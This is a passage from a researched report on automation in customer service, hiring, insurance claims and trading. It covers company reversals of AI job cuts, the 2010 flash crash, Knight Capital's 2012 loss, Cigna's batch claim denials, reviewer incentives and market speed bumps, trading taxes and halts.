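Klarna reports that its own workforce has shrunk by about half since late 2022. Siemiatkowski expects it to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year, according to Fortune (2026). If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 employees in about two years, so his forecast allows for some hiring.

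No law seems to have prompted Klarna to restore customers' access to people, so its decision is some evidence that a company will do this because customers value it. But the decision is weak evidence that the jobs will come back, because Klarna continued to automate and shrink.

### What Commonwealth Bank reversed

Commonwealth Bank began using a voice bot in June 2025 to find out what callers wanted and pass them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service workers. Their jobs were half of the 90 it was cutting at the time, the Cootamundra Herald reports.

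The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21 the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized, telling Information Age it had wrongly judged the jobs unnecessary. The workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

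The reversal affected fewer than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact center staff. Microsoft says the contact center was handling 50,000 phone calls a day while engineers were building the new system. Over a five-day week, the expected reduction of 2,000 calls would be less than 1% of the total, so even a slight rise in demand could have offset it.

Customers contributed to this reversal by continuing to call, but it isn't a clear example of people returning without a rule, because labor law gave the union a forum for its dispute. The bank also kept workers who were about to leave, which is easier than finding and training new ones.

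The bank kept automating. Microsoft reports that in May 2026, about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations were resolved within the messaging channel. This suggests the system handles most routine questions, although Microsoft has an interest in the result and the figure doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank that year, many of them in technology. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there. The bank evidently hadn't changed its approach to staffing when it saved 45 customer service jobs in 2025.

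Other companies have brought people back. In research by the recruiting firm Robert Half, almost a third of US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a job mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one (Information Age, *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI*, 2026). The most common reason was that AI needed more supervision and quality control than they had expected. Others missed their former employees' knowledge of the business or skill with clients.

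Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and its figure counts managers, not jobs. If ten managers each cut ten jobs and three of them later refilled two each, 30% of the managers would have rehired but only 6% of the jobs would have returned. The research also covers many occupations, so the rate for customer service could be higher or lower.

### What customers say and what they choose

About 80% of consumers say they want a human agent, and 40% say they would pay extra to avoid a bot, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents*. Survey respondents can say this without having to pay. A company could find out how many mean it by charging for human service and counting who pays, but neither Klarna's nor Commonwealth Bank's experience provides that test.

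People's actual choices are more mixed. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, most applicants who could choose picked the AI interviewer. A job interview is very different from a dispute over a bill, but the result shows that convenience can outweigh a general preference for people. Customers who use ChatGPT before contacting a company may be making a similar choice.

Gartner's 87% figure is easier to reconcile with this behavior because it concerns having the option to deal with a person. Customers can value that option even if they seldom use it, and infrequent use makes it much cheaper for a company to provide.

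Suppose a conversation with a bot costs a company $2 and one with a person costs $6. If every customer who makes contact starts with the bot and one in ten goes on to a person, the average cost is $2.60 per customer. Removing the human option would save 60 cents of that. If losing a customer costs the company $100, the human option pays for itself as long as it keeps more than six in every 1,000 of these customers from leaving.

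This gives companies a reason to keep some human agents even if no law requires it. The reason is much weaker where customers can't easily leave, for example because of a long contract. It also weakens as more customers ask for a person. If half of them did, the average cost would rise to $5, and the company would be tempted to make its human agents harder to reach. Gartner warns that customers who have to get through several failed AI exchanges before reaching a person are less likely to use the AI tool again.

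### Employers that put people back into hiring

Employers have also added human contact without a law requiring it. If the Greenhouse poll's figures for added human interviews (57%) and structured AI interviews (52%) describe the same group, at least 9% of that group had done both. Those employers added human interviews alongside automation rather than replacing it.

In-person interviews make it much harder for applicants to consult a chatbot unnoticed. The Greenhouse figure doesn't distinguish these interviews from video calls, so it doesn't show how many employers have returned to them.

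Employers can also add interviews without letting more applicants speak to a person. If 1,000 people apply, software picks ten, and a recruiter interviews each of the ten twice instead of once, the employer has doubled its human interviews, but 990 applicants still never meet anyone. The second interview may prevent a bad hire, but it doesn't help a good applicant whom the software rejected.

Referrals and direct outreach let an employer avoid the flood of applications. Losowsky's hire at The Markup shows this can work for one job at an organization with a good network, but a company hiring hundreds of people may run out of contacts.

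Referrals can greatly affect who gets an interview. Suppose an employee recommends 30 of the 1,000 applicants, and the employer interviews six of those 30 and four of the others. A recommended applicant then has a one in five chance of an interview, and anyone else has about a one in 240 chance. The employer may be acting sensibly, since an employee who recommends a poor candidate risks some embarrassment. But a capable newcomer who knows nobody at the company has almost no chance of an interview.

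### Who gets the person

Companies that keep people in service or hiring still have to decide who can reach them.

| Who gets a person | Example | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who asks | Klarna's promise to its customers | Customers who give up before reaching an agent |
| People with sensitive or difficult problems | Commonwealth Bank's messaging system | Customers whose difficulty the software doesn't recognize |
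| Customers who pay more or matter more to the company | Service reserved for premium accounts | Customers with basic accounts |
| People the organization already knows | Hiring through referrals | Applicants without contacts |

Siemiatkowski told the 20VC podcast that AI will be the cheap service everyone gets and human contact will be the "VIP experience," Customer Experience Dive reports. He compared human service to handmade furniture, which people came to appreciate more once factories made cheap furniture. But he also promised a person to everyone who wants one. These descriptions of Klarna's plan are hard to combine, because furniture makers can charge extra for handmade work, whereas a company that offers human service free to everyone has to limit its cost another way.

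ITPro expects reversals like Klarna's to produce two levels of service instead of mass rehiring. That seems plausible where companies can tell which customers are most profitable. A customer with little money may then have to dispute a $30 fee with a bot, while a wealthy customer, to whom $30 matters less, gets a human agent at once.

Commonwealth Bank tries to choose by need. When a customer's wording suggests that they are vulnerable, the system passes them to a specialist with a summary of the conversation so far. This is fairer than choosing by wealth, but it relies on software to detect the problem. Someone too embarrassed to say they can't pay their mortgage may look like any other customer asking about a due date.

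## Do the people who remain still control the outcome?

A customer gains little by reaching a person who can't change the result, and the people who remain may have little control over it. An insurance doctor may sign a denial without opening the patient's file, and a trader may watch a program lose money without knowing how to stop it.

### Four measures of control

| Measure | How it can mislead |
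|---|---|
| Share of decisions a person sees | The person may see only a summary, or approve a whole batch at once |
| Time per decision | An average can hide a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones |
| Share of decisions the person changes | A low share can mean an accurate machine or an inattentive reviewer |
| Ability to stop the system in time | An off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it |

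Time per decision is the easiest measure to calculate. A reviewer who works eight hours without breaks has 28.8 seconds for each of 1,000 cases. With 10,000 cases, the reviewer has under three seconds for each, which isn't enough to read a résumé or a medical record.

The share of decisions a reviewer changes means little without the software's error rate. If a reviewer changes 1% of decisions and the software is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer may be catching every error. But if the software is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer misses at least nine in ten errors.

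Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a good sign either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites several studies in which people often overrode the algorithm. Some judges seem to have had good reasons, such as aggravating circumstances in the case file, but racial bias may explain other overrides.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings. The regulators found that a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

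The program's only target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, using a mix of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time.

Volume was a poor measure of demand. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and then traded them with one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program would sell 2,700 in the next minute instead of 900, even if no new buyer had arrived.

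| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini's price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
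| About 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the five-second pause with the recovery because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own system, but the regulators agreed that the pause helped. Few people could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so programs probably sent most of the new orders, and people contributed by setting up the pause beforehand.

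In individual shares, people did step in, and the results were worse. Many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could decide whether to continue. The staff had to consider whether the price data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could cover only some shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

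With so few firms still posting prices, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some went through at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges canceled these trades after the market closed.

Each firm controlled its own system and used it sensibly, but nobody controlled what happened when many firms stopped at once. There may also have been no obviously faulty program to spot. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-Mini trading records, found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and traded just as they had on the previous three days.

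### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012 began with a faulty program, and the firm's own staff were watching. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

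The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the step that counted completed shares but didn't test whether the old code still worked. When the new program reactivated that code, the server kept sending orders without limit. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

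Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the order system and an error in the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old code too.

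Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have acted within a second. If a person had needed one minute to notice the problem and disconnect the system, the positions would have grown by almost $150 million in that time.

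The SEC doesn't explain how Knight stopped the orders, but it criticizes the firm for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also concludes that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode. That check would have taken little effort, and staff could have done it without having to keep pace with the market.

This case gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that poor control is bad for business. Knight lost far more than the $12 million it agreed to pay to settle the SEC's charges (SEC 2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm within a year. But the risk of such a loss hadn't made Knight careful. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used test data to produce real price quotes, and it fixed little beyond that problem.

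### The seconds Cigna's doctors spent on denials

Insurers don't have to decide medical claims in seconds, but their doctors may still spend very little time on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

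PXDX checks whether a test or treatment is on the list that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen doctors. Officially, a doctor had still reviewed every denial, as many states require.

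Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed payment for routine screenings, and that it didn't deny anyone care because reviews took place after treatment. But a patient can still get the bill. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

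Few patients appeal, so appeals can't show how many mistakes a more careful reviewer would have caught. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Across US insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data reported by PBS News Hour.

PXDX was already more than a decade old when ProPublica reported on it, so a company doesn't need modern AI to reduce human review to a signature. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PXDX cases, which gave them little reason to open a file. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that performance measures and rewards may unintentionally affect how much people rely on AI.

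### Why better AI can weaken the motive to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argued in 2025 that as AI makes fewer mistakes, it becomes harder to motivate people to check its work. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the school's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton. A reviewer who almost never finds an error has little reason to keep looking, and the employer can't easily tell who is looking carefully.

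Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a case takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always reveals any error, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, the bonus must be at least $100, and at 0.1%, at least $1,000. In general, the bonus must be at least *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of checking and *p* is the AI's error rate.

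The employer has to pay this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every result is correct even without a check. It may therefore give up on checks that would be worth making. If an error costs the employer $500 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves $5 on average and takes $1 of effort. But the employer would have to pay about $100 per case to get someone to do it. Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. Others may delay adopting AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

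*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, pay must grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. A more elaborate rule of this kind may slow the rise but cannot cap it.

They propose planting errors for reviewers to find. In the example, if 5% of cases contained a planted error and the reviewer earned $20 for catching one, checking would be worth an average of $1 per case to the reviewer, however reliable the AI was. The employer would pay about $1 per case instead of $100. The employer could also use planted errors to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, which it can't learn from the share of changed decisions alone. But reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones.

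Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't fall below zero. If an employer could fine the reviewer $100 for each missed error, it could create the same motive without paying $100 for every correct result. Few employers can do this, but the threat of losing a job or professional license may work similarly if someone is likely to discover the error.

Reviewers also need to stay skilled enough to recognize errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they leave work to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*) of cases themselves, where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast they learn and *γ* is how fast they forget. If they learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on 50% of cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, and 91% when it fails in 1%.

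An employer that had to do 91% of the work by hand would save little by using AI. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that workers learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If those cases teach them half as much as failures do, the required shares fall to about 15% and 17%, and better AI requires only slightly more practice.

### How often reviewers accept bad advice

Recent experiments suggest that people accept some bad advice from AI but far from all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. An employer could therefore weaken its oversight by letting staff approve a recommendation with one click but making them write a paragraph to reject it.

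*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology and found that AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led people into errors they would probably have avoided on their own. Time pressure didn't make these errors noticeably more common, perhaps because there were too few to detect a difference, but it may have made them more serious.

The closest test of how well people review claims comes from courts. In a default judgment, the court rules for one party because the other hasn't responded, and someone has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people working alone were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. People working with the AI caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad.

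Recruiters can also improve on a machine's shortlist. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored candidate lists for gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.70 on their own and 0.79 after recruiters chose among them. Lists of candidates that recruiters found through manual search scored 0.81, and combining AI recommendations with manual search gave the fairest results.

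Some experts instead rely on AI too little. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Alex Moehring and colleagues' study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet access to it didn't improve their results on average, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight.

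These results are more encouraging than ProPublica's account of Cigna, but they don't contradict it. They come from reviewers who examined each case, so they don't show how well someone would do at a rate of 50 cases in 10 seconds.

### Control through tests, limits and audits

If nobody can review every decision properly, people may achieve more by carefully reviewing a random sample. Someone responsible for 10,000 cases a day could spend five minutes on each of 96 cases instead of under three seconds on every case. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the sample will contain about five errors, and the chance that it contains none is under 1%.

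The same software will have made about 500 errors that day. Finding five of them helps the other 495 people only if the employer rechecks earlier cases. Rarer faults also take longer to find. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, a day's sample has about a 9% chance of including an error, rising to only about 85% after 20 working days.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on overall results. It recommends that people approve the system, monitor it in use, and decide individual cases when a lot of money is at stake or the person affected is vulnerable. It says people cannot approve every action of an AI agent that carries out long tasks. People monitoring such agents need a way to tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual, which Knight's staff lacked when they saw the position growing.

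Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. They discuss audits after the event, real-time monitoring, and steering an agent as it works.

Both trading failures support the case for acting in advance. The exchange's automatic pause helped end the fall in the E-Mini, and a check before the market opened could have saved Knight. But reviews of a system can be as superficial as reviews of individual cases. Knight's compliance department assessed and approved the firm's controls in 2011 without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In 2012 the chief executive signed the required annual certificate without noticing that its wording was wrong.

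The number of systems can also make oversight difficult. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer has 1,000 AI tools, which they think makes meaningful oversight unrealistic. That may be too pessimistic. If a proper audit took one person a week, about 20 people could audit every tool once a year, which a large insurer could afford. Oversight would be much harder if each audit took months or the tools changed every few weeks.

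### Whether control is declining

The flash crash, Knight's loss and Cigna's two months of denials are single episodes, so they can't show whether people are steadily losing control. Testing that claim would require the same measures from the same organizations over several years, and such published figures seem to be rare. The New York Stock Exchange floor's share of trading did fall over time, but that share measures how traders carried out orders, not how well people could stop a faulty program.

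People don't always defer more to a tool as they get used to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Judges don't lose business to faster courts, however, so this finding doesn't rule out an erosion of human control in competitive markets.

Whether people have lost control also depends on how decisions were made before. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It then added the test to the PXDX list, expecting to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Doctors had not been reviewing these claims, so they lost no control over them. The change harmed some patients because Cigna began automatically denying claims it used to pay automatically.

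Insurers may already have some of the data needed to tell whether doctors are reviewing cases faster and reversing fewer proposed denials. Cigna's scorecards tracked how many cases each doctor cleared every month. Several years of such records, together with reversal rates, would show whether either change was happening.

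## Speed limits and trading halts: what slowed automated trading

Measures that slow automated trading can aim to end the race for speed, prevent crashes, or keep people involved in trading decisions. A measure that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. Exchanges and regulators have mostly pursued the first two.

### Delays on incoming orders

The Investors Exchange (IEX) in the US holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds before processing them. The delay protects pegged orders, whose prices automatically follow the best price on the market. When that price changes on other exchanges, IEX updates its pegged orders at once, while a fast trader trying to get the old price has to wait. The delay is long compared with the margins in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured, where a few microseconds often decided the winner.

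The delay works because it is uneven. If an exchange delayed every message equally, their order wouldn't change and the fastest firm would still win. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested both designs on an experimental trading platform where participants could pay for faster technology. Uneven delays reduced this spending by 20% on average, while equal delays didn't reduce it.

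In June 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX as a full exchange and required other trading venues to honor prices that are subject to a small delay (SEC 2016). IEX then moved stocks to exchange trading in alphabetical order by symbol, so *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu 2018) compared stocks that had switched with stocks that hadn't. Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. But IEX had used its delay before it became an exchange, so its new legal status may explain part of the improvement.

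CFA Institute's *IEX Exchange Application* (2015) predicted that investors would "vote with their feet" if IEX's delay solved their problem. IEX's market share had grown from about 0.1% in 2013 to 1.64% in October 2015. Aramian and Comerton-Forde's *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (2023) still put it at only 2.1%. An exchange that small can protect its own users, but fast firms can keep racing everywhere else.

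IEX's position also depends on the order protection rule, the part of Regulation NMS that stops brokers from ignoring the best price. Without the rule, brokers would be freer to bypass an exchange because of its delay. At an SEC roundtable on the regulation in September 2025, the exchange operator Cboe argued for keeping the rule with some changes, according to its *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025).

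### Alpha's unequal delay

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha relaunched on September 21, 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. Firms could pay a higher fee to avoid the delay on orders that only posted a price and met a minimum size, usually 500 shares. They could also withdraw those orders without delay.

Suppose a pension fund wants 5,000 shares and sends orders to several exchanges at once. The orders to other exchanges go through while the order to Alpha is still waiting. A fast firm offering shares at Alpha sees those trades and withdraws its offer before the fund's order reaches it. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that about two-thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha disappeared in this way once orders began to arrive on any exchange, up from 15% before the relaunch.

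Firms that posted prices on Alpha lost less to better-informed traders, but those on other exchanges lost more. Chen and colleagues estimate that spreads across the whole Canadian market widened by about 0.2 cents a share. In *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, however, Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) found no material change in market-wide trading costs, while the average trade on Alpha grew from 150 to 260 shares. They work for Canada's central bank and a securities regulator, and used confidential records that identify individual trading desks.

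The delay's effect is hard to isolate, partly because Alpha changed its fees on the same day. It began paying traders who accepted a posted price and charging those who posted one. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two changes by comparing Alpha with an exchange that had similar fees but no delay. Fast firms earned more from posting prices on Alpha than on the other exchange, and slower firms did worse. A head start of a few milliseconds is useful only to a firm that can react within it, so Alpha's delay gave firms another reason to be fast.

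Alpha has since weakened the protection. In July 2023 it replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond, so a fund can send its order to Alpha a millisecond before its orders to other exchanges and have them all arrive together. TSX (2023) reports that institutions then got 87% of the shares they tried to buy or sell on Alpha, up from 75%, and that Alpha's market share rose from 7.2% to 7.8%. Firms posting prices there lost somewhat more after each trade.

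In 2016 the London-based exchange Aquis went further than a delay and banned firms that trade their own money from accepting posted prices, so they could only post prices themselves. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study in which spreads on Aquis fell by 11%, the number of shares on offer at the best price doubled, and other exchanges suffered no harm. But Aquis lifted the ban in 2023, saying trades were taking longer to complete. Its chief executive said clients now cared more about fast execution than protection from fast traders.

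### Taiwan's move away from batch auctions

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange traded shares in batch auctions about every five seconds, much as Budish and his colleagues recommend. According to the Taipei Times (2020), it switched to continuous trading on March 23, saying this would be more efficient and give traders more information before they traded. If batch auctions protect firms that post prices, those firms should have lost more to faster traders after the switch.

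Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar Korean ones. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that profits from fast trading, used Hong Kong as its comparison in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022).

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Period compared | November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020 | The year before the switch with the year after |
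| Losses to better-informed traders | 36% higher | Not measured |
| Spreads | 5% higher | About 5% lower |
| Shares on offer | 3% fewer at the best price (weak evidence) | More than twice as many across the five best prices |
| Trading volume | Higher | 95% higher, compared with 80% in Hong Kong |

The two estimates of shares on offer can both be right, because firms may have offered more shares at slightly worse prices. The results for spreads conflict. A batch auction has no quoted spread, so both studies estimated one. Indriawan and colleagues used the best prices among orders left over after each auction, while Citadel Securities used how much prices moved in two minutes. Two-minute price changes also reflect news about companies, so they are a less direct measure of the spread.

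Citadel Securities also overstates the effect on volume. It subtracts Hong Kong's 80% growth from Taiwan's 95% and reports a 15% gain, but Taiwan's volume was only about 8% higher than it would have been with 80% growth.

Indriawan and colleagues' finding that total costs rose by 5% after the switch to continuous trading is less secure than their finding that losses to better-informed traders rose by 36%. They divide the spread into those losses and everything else, including profits and the cost of holding shares, which fell by 11%. The losses started from a much smaller base, so applying these percentages to the averages before the switch implies that losses rose by about 1.7 basis points while the rest fell by about 1.9. The total would then be slightly lower, not 5% higher. The estimates adjust for each share's normal variation, which may explain the mismatch. Still, the results support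 the theory that continuous trading exposes posted prices to faster traders more clearly than they show that investors paid more overall.

### Batch auctions in Europe

European traders can choose batch auctions, known as periodic auctions, but continuous trading runs alongside them. Cboe launched its version in 2015. Periodic auctions grew after January 2018, when new EU rules limited dark trading, in which buyers and sellers don't show their orders beforehand. The UK regulator found that the limits were not the only cause of this growth, according to WatersTechnology's *Dark Trading Caps Not Responsible for Periodic Auction Growth, Study Finds*.

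Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) reports that these auctions handled 7.9% of European share trading in early 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier. Cboe runs about four-fifths of this auction trading. Continuous trading on public order books also gained share compared with the previous quarter, which Cboe attributes to investors wanting speed and certainty while prices were volatile. Some investors evidently find auctions less useful when prices move quickly.

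It is unclear whether frequent batch auctions improve the market. A draft paper, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021), found that they made trading somewhat easier and reduced losses to better-informed traders. Zhang and Ibikunle's published version, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, instead associates them with a decline in liquidity, meaning trading became harder or more expensive. The reversal suggests that the result depends on the method.

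Fast traders have also followed investors into periodic auctions. *HFT activity increases periodic auctions costs* describes an eightfold jump in the price movements these auctions generate, which some in the industry blame on high-frequency traders.

The European auctions are a poor test of whether batching ends the race. Traders can start an auction themselves, the auction may last only a fraction of a second, and firms can still use fast equipment in the continuous market. *Experiments in high-frequency trading* tested batch auctions and continuous trading separately in a laboratory. Participants who traded only in batch auctions spent less on speed and had lower trading costs than those who traded continuously.

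### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

Besides devaluing the fast connections that exchanges sell, batch auctions could reduce exchanges' income from trading fees, because each race produces trades. An exchange where races make up as much of the volume as in London could lose fees on up to a fifth of its trading, although other trades would probably replace some of that volume.

Taiwan's exchange gained trading volume when it abandoned batch auctions for continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why exchanges prefer continuous trading even if some investors pay more for it. A single exchange that slows trading also risks losing fast firms to its competitors. When Cboe brought periodic auctions to the US in 2022, it avoided this risk by keeping its continuous market open alongside them.

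Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a "micro-burst fee" that would let exchanges profit from discouraging speed races. Exchanges would charge fast traders for accepting posted prices during sudden surges of messages. In the model behind the proposal, the fee raises more money than exchanges earn by renting space next to their computers, so no exchange has to give up revenue. They say the idea still needs testing in practice.

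Regulators could also reduce what exchanges earn from speed. New EU requirements, due to take effect on August 23, 2026, tie the price of market data to the cost of producing it plus a reasonable margin. Cboe expects its revised fees to bring in the same revenue as before, so its incentives may not change much.

### Charges on messages and taxes on trades

In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms partly by the number of messages they sent. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, by Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan, found that message traffic fell by about 30% and spreads widened by about 9% after the change.

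Spreads probably widened because the charge fell most heavily on firms that post prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs a hundredth of a cent. A firm that updates its prices 1,000 times for every trade pays 10 cents per trade. A firm that waits to trade against outdated prices and sends ten messages per trade pays a tenth of a cent. If the first firm updates less often to save money, its prices go out of date more often and the second firm has more chances to profit from them.

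France has taxed purchases of large French companies' shares since August 2012, first at 0.2% and since April 2025 at 0.4%. The tax applies wherever the trade takes place, but buyers pay only on shares they still hold at the end of the day. A pension fund that buys and keeps €10,000 of shares pays €40, while a high-frequency trader that buys and sells €10 million of shares within the day pays nothing.

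Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* that the French tax reduced trading, made shares harder to trade, and moved some shares from short-term to long-term investors. Shifting shares to long-term investors may be a worthwhile aim, but it is different from ending the race for speed.

Italy introduced a more targeted tax in 2013. It charges high-frequency traders 0.02% on orders they change or withdraw within half a second, once these exceed 60% of their orders. The tax exempts firms whose business is posting prices. This spares them the penalty that Canada's charge imposed for withdrawing outdated prices, but it also leaves much of the fastest trading untaxed.

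### Trading halts

Trading halts are meant to interrupt a fall in prices, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash. They don't make speed less valuable on ordinary days. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the index closed below its level when trading stopped. A halt cannot reverse a fall that bad news justifies, but these halts may still have helped because they gave firms time to raise cash and check their positions.

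A badly designed halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and ending it for the day when the market fell 7%. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had reason to sell quickly before the second one shut them out. The market hit both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that night.

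US exchanges also pause trading in individual shares for five minutes if the price reaches the edge of a permitted range and stays there for 15 seconds. The range should prevent absurd prices like those of the flash crash. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value the funds without reliable prices for some of the shares they held. Pausing one investment can therefore make others harder to value.

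When an auction sets the new price after a trading halt, the first firm to respond has less influence over that price, as in a batch auction. Cboe Europe planned to introduce such auctions in some of its markets in September 2025, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Europe Equities to launch volatility auctions and Multi-day Orders*.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

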